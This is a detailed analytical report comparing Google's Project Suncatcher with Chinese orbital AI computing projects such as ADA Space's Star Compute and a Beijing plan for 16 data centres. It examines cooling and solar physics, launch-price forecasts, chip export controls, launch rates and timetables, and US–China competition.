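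The new order lets engineers use what they learn about heat and power from the first satellite when they prepare the other two. That pair could show that a fast link holds while both ends move, and measure how much time the chips lose waiting for data from each other. But even a successful pair would leave most of the formation problem unsolved, because it has only one distance to control, while a cluster of 81 satellites has 3,240 pairs that must not collide.

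### Google's expectations for the next ten years

Sundar Pichai predicted that orbital data centres would seem normal in "a decade or so", or around the mid-2030s. He was talking about the industry as a whole and did not give a date for a working Suncatcher data centre. Even after the Blue Origin launch planned for 2029, Google would still be far short of a large data centre.

Beals told NPR that he did not expect computing in orbit to become cheaper than computing on the ground within five years, which puts the earliest date after 2031. He also expects the two to coexist for a long time, each handling the work that suits it better.

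## What do heat, launch costs and chips allow?

A gigawatt data centre in orbit is physically possible. By one detailed estimate, it would need about eight square kilometres of solar panels and radiators and weigh around 40,000 tonnes. At 2026 prices, launching that mass would cost at least three times as much as building the power supply, cooling and halls for an equivalent data centre on the ground. Google's argument depends on launch becoming far cheaper by the mid-2030s, and the large Chinese plans need a similar fall.

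### Cooling in a vacuum

The vacuum of space is a very good insulator, like the vacuum in a flask that keeps coffee hot, so cooling there is not free, despite the common claim. Deep space is about 3 degrees above absolute zero, but this cold background helps a satellite's radiators only because it sends almost no heat back.

The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power that each square metre of a surface emits: *q = εσT⁴*. *T* is the absolute temperature in kelvin, and *σ* is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity *ε* is the power the surface emits as a fraction of what a perfect emitter would emit at the same temperature. At 300 kelvin (27 degrees Celsius) and an emissivity of 0.9, a panel emits about 413 watts per square metre from each side. If both sides face open space, radiating 10 kilowatts of heat takes about 12 square metres of panel,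 and radiating a gigawatt takes about 1.2 square kilometres.

Those areas are minimums, because a radiator in low orbit also absorbs heat from sunlight, the Earth's infrared radiation and the rest of the spacecraft. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, subtracts this absorbed heat from the emitted power before calculating the area. Its main example assumes 150 watts per square metre, which makes a radiator at 350 kelvin 30 per cent larger. Absorbing the same amount on each side would make the cooler panel described above 57 per cent larger, bringing the gigawatt radiator to about 1.9 square kilometres.

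Direct sunlight is a bigger problem for radiators. A white surface that absorbs a fifth of sunlight takes in about 270 watts per square metre when it faces the Sun, two-thirds of what it emits at 300 kelvin. Engineers therefore keep radiators edge-on to the Sun or in the shade of the solar panels.

Raising the radiator's temperature from 350 to 385 kelvin (77 to 112 degrees Celsius) cuts its ideal area by almost a third. But the chips have to be hotter than the radiator. Hotter chips leak more current and wear out sooner, according to *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026).

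Gaalema, Indyk and Staley (2026), in *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels*, take the opposite approach and propose a large, cool radiator. Each panel in their design has solar cells on the front, a radiator on the back and chips in between, so the chips could run at about 40 degrees Celsius. They estimate that warming the coolant from 35 to 60 degrees would raise the energy a chip needs for each token by more than 30 per cent. Their satellite would be 20 metres wide and 2.2 kilometres long, weigh 150 tonnes and supply 16 megawatts. That is less than 10 kilograms per kilowatt, a quarter or less of the figure for most designs. But the design assumes custom versions of every component, and the paper extrapolates its chip figures from one Nvidia processor's published operating point.

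Heat can quickly stop a computer in orbit. Li and colleagues found that one AI accelerator running at full load on BUPT-1, a small university satellite, took about nine hours to heat its cooling surface to the 30-degree limit. With two accelerators running, the surface reached the limit in about 40 minutes. The operating system stopped the first task after about 50 minutes, and the satellite switched off the second accelerator after 110 minutes. Doubling the heat shortened the time so much because one accelerator had produced only slightly more heat than the surface could shed.

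BUPT-1 is only about 30 centimetres long, so it has little surface to radiate heat from. ADA Space's liquid-cooled Libra, which trained a model for 45 minutes, is a better guide to cooling larger satellites.

### Solar panels and total mass

Sunlight in orbit delivers 1,361 watts per square metre. Solar panels that convert 30 per cent of it into electricity produce about 408 watts per square metre, so a gigawatt takes about 2.5 square kilometres of panels. This assumes that the panels are new and always face the Sun, and that no power is lost between the panels and the chips.

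To allow for the losses, Turyshev takes 300 watts per square metre as a realistic output, adds 25 per cent for equipment such as pumps and radios, and assumes the panels lose 15 per cent of their power over their working life. The table shows the result for one megawatt of computing.

| Part of the satellite | Area (square metres) | Mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 5,640 | 16.9 |
| Radiators | 2,500 | 12.5 |
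| Structure, propulsion, shielding and other equipment | – | 5–30 |
| Total | 8,140 | 34–59 |

Turyshev uses 40 kilograms per kilowatt as a representative value, which gives 40,000 tonnes for one gigawatt. At that rate, the 16 gigawatts in the Beijing institute's plan would come to 640,000 tonnes.

The figures include no batteries because they assume a dawn-dusk orbit. BUPT-1 needs batteries because it regularly passes through the Earth's shadow. When it computed continuously for several days, it used an average of about 35 per cent of its battery capacity between charges, above the design limit of 30 per cent. Li and colleagues estimate that even raising the average from 25 to 30 per cent would shorten the battery's life by about a quarter.

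### Google's forecast of launch prices

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that launch to low orbit could cost $200 or less per kilogram by the mid-2030s. They reach this figure in two ways and stress that neither is a full economic analysis.

Their first method extends SpaceX's past prices. Adjusted for inflation, these fell from at least $30,000 a kilogram on the company's first rocket, Falcon 1, to about $1,800 on Falcon Heavy, by which time SpaceX had launched about 400 tonnes in total. The researchers read this as a fall of about 20 per cent each time the total mass doubles. At that rate, cutting the price from $1,800 to $200 would take almost ten more doublings, bringing the total to about 370,000 tonnes.

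That would take about 180 flights a year for ten years by Starship, SpaceX's very large new rocket, if each flight carried 200 tonnes. The result depends heavily on the rate at which prices fall. Google's researchers got rates of 18 to 24 per cent, depending on the starting point and price data they used. The table applies their method to both ends of that range.

| Fall in price per doubling | Mass SpaceX must launch (tonnes) | Starship flights per year for ten years |
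|---|---|---|
| 18% | 860,000 | 430 |
| 20% | 370,000 | 180 |
| 24% | 100,000 | 50 |

SpaceX's recent prices also cast doubt on the curve. The company has launched thousands of tonnes since Falcon Heavy first flew in 2018, mostly its own Starlink satellites. According to the curve, that should have brought the price below $1,000 a kilogram, yet the Google paper gives the current price on a Falcon 9 as $3,600 a kilogram. SpaceX's own costs have probably fallen, but it has had too little competition to need to pass on the savings, and a customer such as Google would benefit only if it did.

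The second method estimates what a future version of Starship would cost SpaceX to fly:

- about $460 a kilogram if SpaceX used each rocket once
- up to $60 if it flew each part ten times
- up to $15 if it flew each part 100 times.

Fuel alone would cost about $8 per kilogram of payload. If each part flew ten times and SpaceX took a 75 per cent profit margin, the highest estimate of its current margin, customers would pay just under $250 per kilogram. This is the stronger of the two arguments because it calculates the price from the cost of the rocket's parts and fuel. It still depends on SpaceX recovering and quickly reflying the upper stage, which returns from orbit much faster than the booster and is much harder to bring back intact.

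The forecast is also partly circular. Google's researchers think SpaceX is unlikely to launch so much without large new constellations from other companies, and suggest orbital AI as one source of that demand. Cheap launch would then depend partly on orbital data centres, which depend on cheap launch. Solar panels got through a similar stage with government subsidies and decades of steady demand.

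### What cheap launch would leave to pay for

To compare launch costs with electricity prices, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues divide the cost of launching a satellite by its power output and working life. A Starlink v2 mini weighs 575 kilograms, generates an estimated 28 kilowatts and lasts five years. At $3,600 a kilogram, launching it costs about $14,700 for each kilowatt-year of power. At $200 a kilogram, it would cost about $810, which is comparable to the $570 to $3,000 that American data centres pay for the same amount of electricity.

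Starlink is a favourable example because it weighs only about 21 kilograms per kilowatt and does not carry racks of AI chips or the radiators to cool them. The older satellites in the paper would cost up to $7,500 per kilowatt-year even at the lower launch price. But at Turyshev's more realistic 40 kilograms per kilowatt, a launch price of $200 per kilogram works out at $1,600 per kilowatt-year, still well within the range for electricity on the ground.

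The comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellites. The paper excludes chips because both kinds of data centre need them, and excludes buildings and other infrastructure as a separate cost. In orbit, the solar panels and radiators are the infrastructure, so the comparison omits their cost.

Turyshev puts the cost of a ground data centre's power equipment, cooling and buildings, excluding the chips, at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. If satellites weigh 40 kilograms per kilowatt, building and launching them must together cost no more than $250 to $1,000 a kilogram to match that. The public price of a Falcon 9 launch alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times that limit.

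His limit is somewhat unfavourable to orbit because it does not include the electricity a ground data centre has to buy. Adding five years of electricity at Google's figures would raise the limit by about $70 to $375 a kilogram. But buildings and grid connections on the ground last much longer than five years, while the satellites would need replacing.

If launch fell to $200 a kilogram, Turyshev's limit would leave $50 to $800 a kilogram for building the satellite. ADA Space's expected price of about 28 million yuan per satellite is roughly $19,000 a kilogram, if each weighs a little over 200 kilograms. That price includes the chips and the company's profit, and mass production would lower it. But it would still have to fall by a factor of at least 20 to meet that limit, so building the satellites could be as big an obstacle as launching them.

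*Deep Tech to Space* (2026), which is more optimistic about the technology, also concludes that data centres in space cannot yet compete on cost.

Even with cheap launch, only some kinds of computing would be suitable for orbit. Turyshev estimates that a one-megawatt satellite with one 200-gigabit-per-second laser link to the ground could exchange about 15 gigabytes for each kilowatt-hour its chips use, after allowing for clouds and time out of view. That suits long simulations and film rendering, but services that constantly exchange data with users or storage on Earth are poor candidates. On-board processing has the best prospects in his model.

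### "Up to 100 times" the cost

Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's head of data centre energy, has been much less optimistic than the company's researchers. In early November 2026, The Information's *Google Energy Chief* reported her saying that data centres in space could cost up to 100 times as much as those on Earth. She called for exploring all the options on Earth before going to space.

Corio spoke at a conference in California, mainly about data centres on the ground. According to TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?*, she argued that the United States has enough power and that permits and grid-connection studies cause the real delays. If she is right, faster approvals would weaken the main reason for going to orbit.

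The reports do not explain how she arrived at 100, or whether she meant current costs or those of the 2030s. The number is plausible for the infrastructure alone at current prices. With ADA Space's satellite price and a Falcon 9 launch, a satellite weighing 40 kilograms per kilowatt would cost about $900,000 per kilowatt, or 22 to 90 times Turyshev's figures for the ground. The number is much less plausible for a whole data centre, since chips make up a large share of the total cost and cost about the same wherever they run.

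Some investors have assumed that every part of a data center would cost 100 times as much in orbit as on the ground. On that basis, the short seller Jim Chanos estimated a cost of $5 trillion per gigawatt. The investment site TIKR calculated that computers that pay for themselves within a year on the ground could take up to a century to do so in orbit. Both calculations probably exaggerate the problem, because they multiply even the cost of the chips by 100.

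TechRadar quotes no new response from the Suncatcher team. If Corio was describing current costs, her remark is compatible with both Google's forecast for the mid-2030s and Beals's view that orbit will not be cheaper within five years. Musk, however, expects that around the end of 2028 SpaceX will begin adding more computing capacity in orbit each month than is added on the ground, but SpaceX warned in its share prospectus that its orbital data centres might never be commercially viable.

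### Chinese and American rockets

Each country's own rockets largely determine how much computing it can put in orbit. US export rules keep American satellites off Chinese rockets, and the Chinese projects launch at home, so lower launch prices in one country would not directly help the other.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Space AI Infrastructure*, match different rockets to different uses. Single-use rockets are good enough for putting AI on individual satellites, partly reusable ones suit networks whose satellites need regular replacement, and data centres need fully reusable heavy rockets. By this measure, China already has the rockets it needs for on-board processing, but its plans for gigawatt data centres depend on the fully reusable heavy kind, which neither China nor the United States had in routine service when those plans appeared.

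The table shows how many flights it would take to launch 40,000 tonnes, the approximate mass of a one-gigawatt data centre.

| Rocket | Country | Approximate capacity to low orbit (tonnes) | Flights needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetica-2 | China | 12 | 3,300 |
| Falcon 9, recovering its booster | United States | 17 | 2,400 |
| Long March 5B | China | 25 | 1,600 |
| New Glenn | United States | 45 | 890 |
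| Starship, planned version | United States | 200 | 200 |

The real numbers would be higher, because a dawn-dusk orbit takes more energy to reach than the lowest orbits. CAS Space's Kinetica-2 can carry 12 tonnes to an altitude of 200 kilometres but 8 tonnes to a sun-synchronous orbit at 500 kilometres, according to Yicai Global's *CAS Space Launches 18 Satellites for China's Starlink-Like Project*. At 8 tonnes per flight, a gigawatt would take 5,000 flights.

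The United States has a long lead in reusing rockets. SpaceX first reflew a Falcon 9 booster in 2017 and has since flown some boosters more than 30 times, though it still discards the upper stage on every flight. It also reflew a Starship booster in May 2025, and Blue Origin landed its first New Glenn booster that November. China first tried to recover an orbital rocket's booster in December 2025. LandSpace's Zhuque-3 reached orbit, but its booster crashed while trying to land. A successful landing would not by itself close the gap, because the savings come from flying the same booster many times.

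Chinese launch prices are harder to establish, but ADA Space's accounts allow an estimate. The company spent 112 million yuan (about $16 million) on launch services in 2025. This was probably for the first 12 satellites, since the supplier was based in Shanghai, where the Long March 2D rocket that launched them comes from. That rocket can carry at most about four tonnes to low orbit, so the price was at least $4,000 a kilogram. This is not far above the Falcon 9's price, which suggests that the current price gap matters less than how much further each country can cut its costs.

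Computing satellites will also have to compete for space on Chinese rockets. In November 2026, Kinetica-2 launched 18 satellites for Qianfan, a planned internet network of more than 15,000 satellites, of which only 274 were in orbit. The rocket's chief engineer, Yang Haoliang, said frequent, reliable and cheap launches were the key to building such networks. Qianfan could help lower launch costs by giving Chinese companies a reason to build better rockets, but until they do, it will take up much of the launch capacity.

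### Processors and US export controls

BUPT-1 is the Chinese satellite with the most clearly documented processors. Li and colleagues report that it carried two Atlas 200 DK AI accelerator boards from the Chinese company Huawei and two Raspberry Pi 4Bs, cheap British-designed computers popular with hobbyists. None was made specially for space.

The chips in more powerful Chinese satellites can't be determined from the satellites' published ratings. Libra is rated at 32 petaflops, about as much as 16 Nvidia H100 processors. ADA Space could have reached that with a small number of American chips or a larger number of Chinese ones.

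Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, though it has changed the rules several times. The controls can hardly stop China from flying test satellites, which need a few dozen chips at most, but a gigawatt data centre would need hundreds of thousands. Those chips would have to come from Chinese factories, which also face restrictions on the machines they can buy, or from imports that the United States could cut off.

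A less efficient chip is also a bigger handicap in orbit than on the ground. If a Chinese chip needs twice as much power for the same work, a data centre on the ground can buy more electricity, which is relatively cheap in parts of China, but a satellite needs twice the area of solar panels and radiators. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, each extra kilowatt would cost about $140,000 to launch at current Falcon 9 prices. Export controls could therefore raise the cost of China's orbital data centres even if Chinese companies can make all the chips they need. Google designs its own TPUs and does not face this restriction.

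The United States has also long controlled exports of radiation-hardened chips. These controls matter less for AI satellites now that China and the United States are both flying ordinary commercial processors.

### Radiation, repairs and replacement

Radiation has so far caused fewer problems than heat. The unhardened computers on BUPT-1 ran for months without a detected radiation error, while overheating ended two tasks. Larger chips in higher orbits may do worse. Google's proton tests were encouraging, but they assumed shielding equivalent to 10 millimetres of aluminium, which weighs 27 kilograms per square metre. Turyshev expects chips behind only a few millimetres to receive about 5,000 rads over five years in a dawn-dusk orbit, more than twice the dose at which the memory in Google's chips began to show irregularities. Thinner shielding would save weight, but spare chips may add some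 of it back.

Making satellites repairable also adds weight. Replaceable parts need extra valves, pumps and couplings so that a robot can disconnect one radiator panel without draining the whole cooling system. Operators could instead leave failed parts in place and launch new satellites. If 10 per cent of satellites fail each year, Turyshev calculates that computing over a five-year mission costs 27 per cent more than it would if none failed. The figure rises to 93 per cent if the satellites also lose 20 per cent of their relative value each year as better chips appear on the ground.

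Operators on the ground can replace ageing chips and keep their buildings, cooling systems and grid connections, but an orbital operator would usually have to replace the whole satellite. If satellites last five years, a one-gigawatt orbital data centre would need about 8,000 tonnes of new ones every year to stay the same size. If they last three years, the low end of ADA Space's design life, it would need more than 13,000 tonnes.

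## How do the Chinese projects and Suncatcher compare in scale and timetable?

China's ADA Space has put 20 satellites in orbit for its Star Compute programme, compared with one for Google's Suncatcher. Some Chinese satellites have also linked up by laser, which Google will not try before 2027. The Beijing institute's plan for 16 data centres is by far the largest. Google has announced neither a final size nor a completion date, so nobody can compare the finished systems. All three projects are at a very early stage. To meet its target for 2030, ADA Space would have to launch satellites about 22 times as fast as it has so far.

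### The three projects side by side

The table marks each entry as flown, funded or announced. "Funded" means the developer has an agreement with a supplier or customer. Some announced missions may also have funding, but no such agreement is public.

| | Star Compute (ADA Space) | Beijing 16-centre plan | Project Suncatcher (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites in orbit | Flown: 20 | Flown: 1 | Flown: 1 |
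| Nominal computing power | Flown: nearly 50 POPS, in mixed number formats | Flown: 25 POPS (4-bit) | Flown: four TPUs, with 7.3 POPS (8-bit) if they are Trillium chips |
| Laser link speed shown in orbit | Flown: links among six satellites, speed unpublished | Flown: a laser terminal, but no reported link to another computing satellite | None flown |
| Next mission | Announced: 14 satellites by the end of 2026 | Announced: a second-generation test satellite, in development in 2027 | Announced: two linked satellites in 2027. Funded: launch of several larger ones in early 2029 |
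| Stated final size | Announced: 2,800 satellites with about 1.1 million petaflops | Announced: 16 centres of about one gigawatt each | None announced |
| Target year | Announced: about 1,000 satellites before 2030, all before 2035 | Announced: large-scale assembly in 2031–2035, with no firm date for all 16 | None announced |
| Purpose | Announced: AI computing for robots, vehicles and software agents on Earth | Announced: satellite data first, then large data centres | Announced: a data centre able to train large AI models |

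The table leaves out Zhejiang Lab's constellation because its 12 satellites already appear under Star Compute. *力箭一号“一箭5星”发射成功* (付, 2026) lists the lab among the developers of another satellite, Jitian Star A-04, which launched with Chenguang-1 in July.

*国星宇航一箭八星发射圆满成功 “星算”计划预计2030年前完成千星规模组网和商用* (温, 2026) puts Star Compute's final computing targets at around 100,000 petaflops for inference and a million petaflops for training, which are orders of magnitude rather than exact figures. More than 95 per cent of the first 1,000 satellites would do inference, and ADA Space wants to test a very large training satellite before 2030. Most of the training capacity, which makes up about nine-tenths of the planned total, would therefore come in the 2030s.

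The Beijing plan also starts with easier work. Its first phase, which runs to 2027, aims to process data from space in orbit, according to Yicai's *京沪抢抓太空算力未来产业* (2026). Google's published plans don't include this intermediate step. Rojas notes that Google has not said when, or whether, Suncatcher will move beyond prototypes to a working system.

### Peak computing power

Google's four chips may have a higher nominal speed than China's first 12 computing satellites combined. Google rates Trillium, the TPU generation it tested for radiation, at about 1,836 TOPS per chip for 8-bit numbers. Four would total about 7.3 POPS, compared with the 5 POPS stated for the 12 satellites. But accounts of the flight don't name the TPU generation, so 7.3 POPS is a calculation that assumes Trillium chips, not a published rating for the satellite.

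The comparison with 5 POPS is also out of date. ADA Space's total rose to about 50 POPS with its second group, as Zhitong Finance reports. 东方天算 (2026), a Shanghai company, built computers for six of the eight new satellites and rates each at a peak of about 2 petaflops. If Libra's processors are separate from these, the ratings add up to 49, with 32 from Libra, 12 from the six computers and 5 from the first group. The total is therefore probably a sum of individual ratings, which doesn't show whether the satellites can work together.

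The next table converts the ratings to 8-bit operations, on the assumption that a chip runs twice as fast whenever the numbers are half as long. This is only roughly true.

| Hardware | Nominal rating | Number format | Approximate 8-bit rating (POPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 12 Chinese satellites | 5 POPS | Unclear | 5–10 |
| Libra | 32 petaflops | 8-bit | 32 |
| Chenguang-1 | 25 POPS | 4-bit | 12.5 |
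| Suncatcher prototype, all four TPUs | 7.3 POPS, if Trillium | 8-bit | 7.3 |
| Suncatcher prototype, one TPU | 1.8 POPS, if Trillium | 8-bit | 1.8 |

If the 5 POPS was a 16-bit figure, the first 12 satellites would have about 10 POPS in 8-bit operations, and Google's chips would no longer be ahead of them. News reports often leave out the number format. The Beijing News gave Chenguang-1's speed as 25,000 TOPS without giving the format, while Shanghai Securities News's *算力上天再进一步！* (2026) specified 4-bit numbers. Chenguang-1 is less than twice as fast as Google's satellite when both are measured in the same format, but a reader who saw only the Beijing News report could think it was more than three times as fast.

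Google's satellite also can't reach its full rated speed, because it runs only one TPU at a time, for 15 to 20 minutes. At its rated speed, one Trillium chip would perform about 2.2 billion billion operations in 20 minutes. Libra's 45.5-minute training run could have reached 87 billion billion, about 40 times as many. Neither developer has published the speed its chips actually achieved.

Electrical power is a better guide to the size of a computing satellite, because power supply and cooling limit the speed its chips can sustain. Suncatcher's prototype has one kilowatt of solar panels, Chenguang-1 has up to six, and Libra's cooling system is in the 10-kilowatt class. These figures measure different parts of the satellites, but they suggest that the Chinese ones are several times larger.

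China has more computing power in orbit, mainly because Google chose to fly a small test. Google could close the gap quickly with larger satellites. If each satellite on the 2029 launch carried 24 chips as fast as Trillium, it would have 44 POPS, nearly as much as ADA Space's whole fleet has now. But ADA Space hopes to have hundreds more satellites by then.

### Laser links in orbit

China also leads on laser links. Six of the first 12 satellites have connected, using terminals rated at up to 100 gigabits per second, but the speed they reached has not been published.

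Some evidence suggests that the satellites have shared work. China in Space describes a task for the Qwen3 language model that they reportedly processed together in under two minutes. The account omits how many satellites took part and how much data they exchanged. If each handled a separate part of the task, they would have needed very little communication.

Other Chinese companies have faster links. Lanta Intelligent reached 400 gigabits per second with two test satellites launched in November 2024, according to Yicai's *朱雀二号改进型遥四一箭十星* (2026). Two newer Lanta satellites launched on the same rocket as ADA Space's eight in October 2026. Laser Starcom, which supplied Chenguang-1's terminal, has reported the same speed between its own satellites. ADA Space and the Beijing institute could therefore probably buy much faster equipment than the first group carries.

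Even 400 gigabits per second is only a twenty-fifth of the 10 terabits per second that Google wants on each link. Google has reached 800 gigabits per second in each direction, but only in a laboratory. Google's design is more ambitious, but China has more experience keeping lasers pointed at moving satellites. ADA Space has not yet published laser results from its second group.

### How fast ADA Space would have to launch

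ADA Space launched 12 satellites on 14 May 2025 and eight more over the next 17 months, to 14 October 2026, or about one every two months. Including the first 12 gives a more generous average of about 1.2 a month.

To have 1,000 satellites in orbit by the end of 2029, ADA Space would need to launch another 980 in about 37 months, or about 26 a month. The third group of 14 would barely change that rate. China's Qianfan internet network, a much larger effort, averaged about ten a month between its first launch in August 2024 and November 2026.

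The satellites' short lives make the later target even harder to meet. ADA Space designs them to last three to five years, so any satellite working at the end of 2034 would normally have been launched within the previous five years. Launching all 2,800 in that time would mean about 47 satellites a month, or about 78 a month if they lasted only three years.

The company's permit plans also fall short of its 2030 target. It probably has approval for 38 more satellites, enough for about six weeks at the required rate, and expects to ask for another 100 by 2028. If it launched all 138 by the end of 2028, it would still need to launch about 840 in 2029, or 70 a month. Customers had ordered only 114 satellites by late October 2026, about 12 per cent of the 980 the plan requires. Having 1,000 in orbit before 2030 therefore looks very unlikely, although a few hundred would still be a large constellation.

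No similar calculation is possible for the other two projects, because the Beijing institute has not published how many modules each centre would need and Google has no target number of satellites. Google's known plans are for three small prototypes by the end of 2027 and several larger satellites in 2029.

### What 2,800 satellites would weigh

China in Space reports that the third group's 14 satellites weigh 3,000 kilograms in total, or about 214 kilograms each. At that average, all 2,800 would weigh about 600 tonnes.

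China could launch that much with rockets it already has. The Zhuque-2E, which carried the second group, can take four tonnes to a sun-synchronous orbit at 500 kilometres, Yicai reports. By mass alone, one flight could carry 18 of the satellites, and the remaining 980 would take 55 flights, or one every three weeks until the end of 2029. The October flight came 29 days after the previous Zhuque-2E launch, according to Deng. At that pace, the rocket would make somewhat fewer flights than ADA Space needs, even if it carried nothing else. Building and paying for the first 1,000 satellites is more likely to limit the project than finding rockets powerful enough to launch them.

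But 600 tonnes is almost certainly too low for the computing power that ADA Space has announced. If Libra's 32 petaflops use 10 kilowatts, 1.1 million petaflops would use about 340 megawatts. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, the figure Turyshev uses for orbital data centres, the satellites would weigh nearly 14,000 tonnes. Even if chips became ten times as efficient, the total would still be about 1,400 tonnes. Either the satellites will have to be much heavier, or the company is counting on very large improvements in chips and cooling.

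The Beijing plan is larger again. Its 16 gigawatts would be almost 50 times those 340 megawatts.

Google's next steps are small compared with either plan, but its 2029 launch could be much larger than anything ADA Space has flown. At 214 kilograms each, ADA Space's 20 satellites would weigh about 4.3 tonnes. New Glenn can lift about 45 tonnes to the lowest orbits, so Google could launch several times that mass in one flight. The mass of Google's cargo is not yet public.

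The cluster in Google's paper, which is only an example, has 81 satellites. With 24 Trillium chips on each satellite, it would have about 3,600 POPS, or 0.3 per cent of Star Compute's final target. But all 1,944 chips could work on one model if the laser links performed as planned. Star Compute's satellites would be spread over several kinds of orbit, which suits many separate inference tasks much better than one large training run.

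### Which dates the projects have met

Most of the projects have launched their first satellites within months of the dates they gave. The table compares those dates with the projects' status in early December 2026.

| Plan | Earlier date | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| ADA Space's second group | 2026 | Eight satellites launched on 14 October 2026 |
| ADA Space's third group | Fourth quarter of 2026 | No launch reported |
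| Chenguang-1 | Late 2025 or early 2026 | Launched on 24 July 2026 |
| Google's two linked prototypes | Early 2027 | One satellite launched on 1 October 2026, with a linked pair to follow in 2027 |
| Zhejiang Lab's first 100 satellites | 2027 | 12 launched |

ADA Space launched eight satellites from its second group on time, but they may not be the whole group. 第一财经's *国星宇航“星算”计划02组首批8颗卫星将于近期择机发射* (2026), citing the company, calls them the group's first batch. They left the factory on 1 September and launched six weeks later. On the same schedule, the third group would have had to leave the factory by mid-November to launch before the end of the year. No launch date was public by early December, so a delay into 2027 looks likely.

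Chenguang-1 was about four months late, even if "early 2026" meant the end of March. The institute may have been waiting for a rocket, since China in Space reported in February that the satellite's development had finished late the previous year. The project's consortium grew from 24 to 54 members in a year, according to The Beijing News. The institute has to build a first computing constellation by the end of 2027, and its next test satellite is still in development.

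IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s Project Suncatcher* gave early 2027 as the launch date for the original pair of satellites. Google launched a single satellite at least three months before then, but it will test a link between two satellites on time only if the new pair launches in early 2027.

Zhejiang Lab engineer Li Chao gave 2032 as the target date for about 1,000 satellites, but *一箭十星！* (2026), a report in the Hangzhou newspaper 都市快报, gives 2035. The lab may have delayed its target, or the reporter may have made a mistake. The target of about 100 satellites by 2027 is easier to check. Even to meet it by the end of that year, the lab needs to launch about seven a month.

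Neither country has been clearly more punctual. Google and ADA Space each met or beat a launch date, though possibly with fewer satellites than planned, and Beijing's delay was fairly short. These launches are also poor evidence about the targets for the 2030s, because launching one test satellite on time takes very different skills from building hundreds a year or assembling a gigawatt data centre in orbit.

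### Where no comparison is possible

The projects cannot yet be compared on cost. ADA Space expects to sell its satellites for about 28 million yuan each, but Google has not published the price of its prototype, and the Beijing institute has not published one for Chenguang-1. The cost of a given amount of completed computing work would be more useful than the price per satellite, because it also reflects how long each satellite lasts and how much of the time its chips can run.

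Reliability is just as uncertain. ADA Space's first satellites have been in orbit for almost 19 months, far longer than Google's two, so the company has more experience with ageing equipment. But its published results do not include total computing hours, failures or radiation errors. Google has detailed results from radiation tests of its TPUs at a particle accelerator on the ground, but has not yet published error rates from orbit.

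China is ahead in letting other organisations use its satellites. Chenguang-1 has run models for China Mobile's research institute, the company Zhongke Tianta and the satellite maker Spacety, and is now open to universities and other companies. Google has so far used its prototype for its own tests. Most of this work is still experimental, but early users can help engineers find problems.

The first fairly direct comparison could come in 2027, when Google plans to fly its pair of linked satellites and ADA Space may publish laser results from its second group of satellites. The most useful numbers would be the speed each link sustains and how long the chips sit idle waiting for data.

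## Is it a race between the United States and China?

It is partly a race. The largest Chinese and American plans would put data centres in similar orbits within about a decade, and both governments want to lead in space. But Google competes mainly with other American companies, and the first reports of its launch talks with SpaceX did not mention China. SpaceX's plans are much more like the largest Chinese ones than Suncatcher is.

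### Where the comparison with China came from

The Wall Street Journal's story of 12 May 2026, which To Vima republished, described Google and SpaceX as future competitors in orbital computing. Babu and Singh wrote for Reuters the same day that the two companies were "racing toward the same frontier". The headline of Bisnow's *Google, SpaceX In Talks To Launch Orbital Data Centers* mentioned a "space race", but the article was about American companies. Even the Chinese website cislunarspace.cn named only American competitors in *Google in Talks with SpaceX Over Orbital Data Center Launch Deal*.

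The comparison with China came from broader articles published around the same time. Nikkei Asia's *The AI space race*, from May 2026, came closest to linking the two stories. It discussed Suncatcher alongside ADA Space's first 12 satellites but did not mention the launch talks. Its evidence of a national race came largely from investors. Hong Shangguan, a Chinese venture investor, called orbital data centres "the latest front of the great competition between the US and China". John Shaw, a former deputy commander of US Space Command who now invests in space companies, called protecting American capabilities in space a "strategic necessity". He was talking about space infrastructure in general, so the remark is weak evidence about AI data centres.

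A South China Morning Post article from the same month opened with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that began the first space race in 1957. The summary in PulseAugur's *US, China vie for dominance in space-based computing infrastructure* puts the United States ahead, mainly because of SpaceX. China in Space's *China's Space Enterprises Quietly Lead in-Space AI Compute Capabilities* instead gives China "a likely lead". Both could be right, since the United States has better rockets and China has more computing satellites in orbit.

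The idea of a race predates Google's announcement of Suncatcher. The Star published *Did China just take the lead in race for space-based AI computing* (2025) eight days after the first Chinese launch and almost six months before the announcement.

*China-US Competition in Frontier Tech Lifts Off into Space Orbit* (2026), published in June by the Shanghai outlet City News Service, is the clearest attempt to fit a deal between Google and SpaceX into a US–China race. It covers Google's contract to rent SpaceX's computers, not the launch talks. It treats the contract as proof that SpaceX's infrastructure is commercially viable and as a possible step toward computing in orbit. But the rented computers are on the ground, so the contract shows demand for AI chips, not for putting them in space.

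### Talk of leadership in both countries

Chinese experts describe orbital computing as a competition. Xie Lina, quoted in cislunarspace.cn's *China's Space Computing Push* (2026), said China was the first country to network computing satellites in orbit and was deploying them faster than any other country. The full title of *Seizing strategic high ground of space computing power*, the article in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' bulletin, also refers to a "global competition landscape".

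Jalopnik's *Now It's A MechaSpace Race*, citing Reuters, reported that China had made a space-based AI data centre an official goal of its five-year plan. That would be stronger evidence of a national effort than a city's plan. But CASC itself set the gigawatt target that often appears in such reports.

American officials use similar language. USCC's *The Final Frontier* (2025), a report by a commission that advises Congress on China, warns that if the United States gives up its lead, China could make other countries depend on Chinese systems and standards for a long time. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Ensuring American Space Superiority". NASA wrote of "American superiority in space" even in a filing that objected to an American company's satellites.

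### Military uses

Militaries have good reasons to want on-board processing. A satellite that finds a warship in its own images only has to send down the ship's position. Such a short message is harder to jam because the satellite can repeat it or spread it across many frequencies. A model on China's first computing satellites has already identified bridges and stadiums, and a similar one could be trained to look for ships or aircraft.

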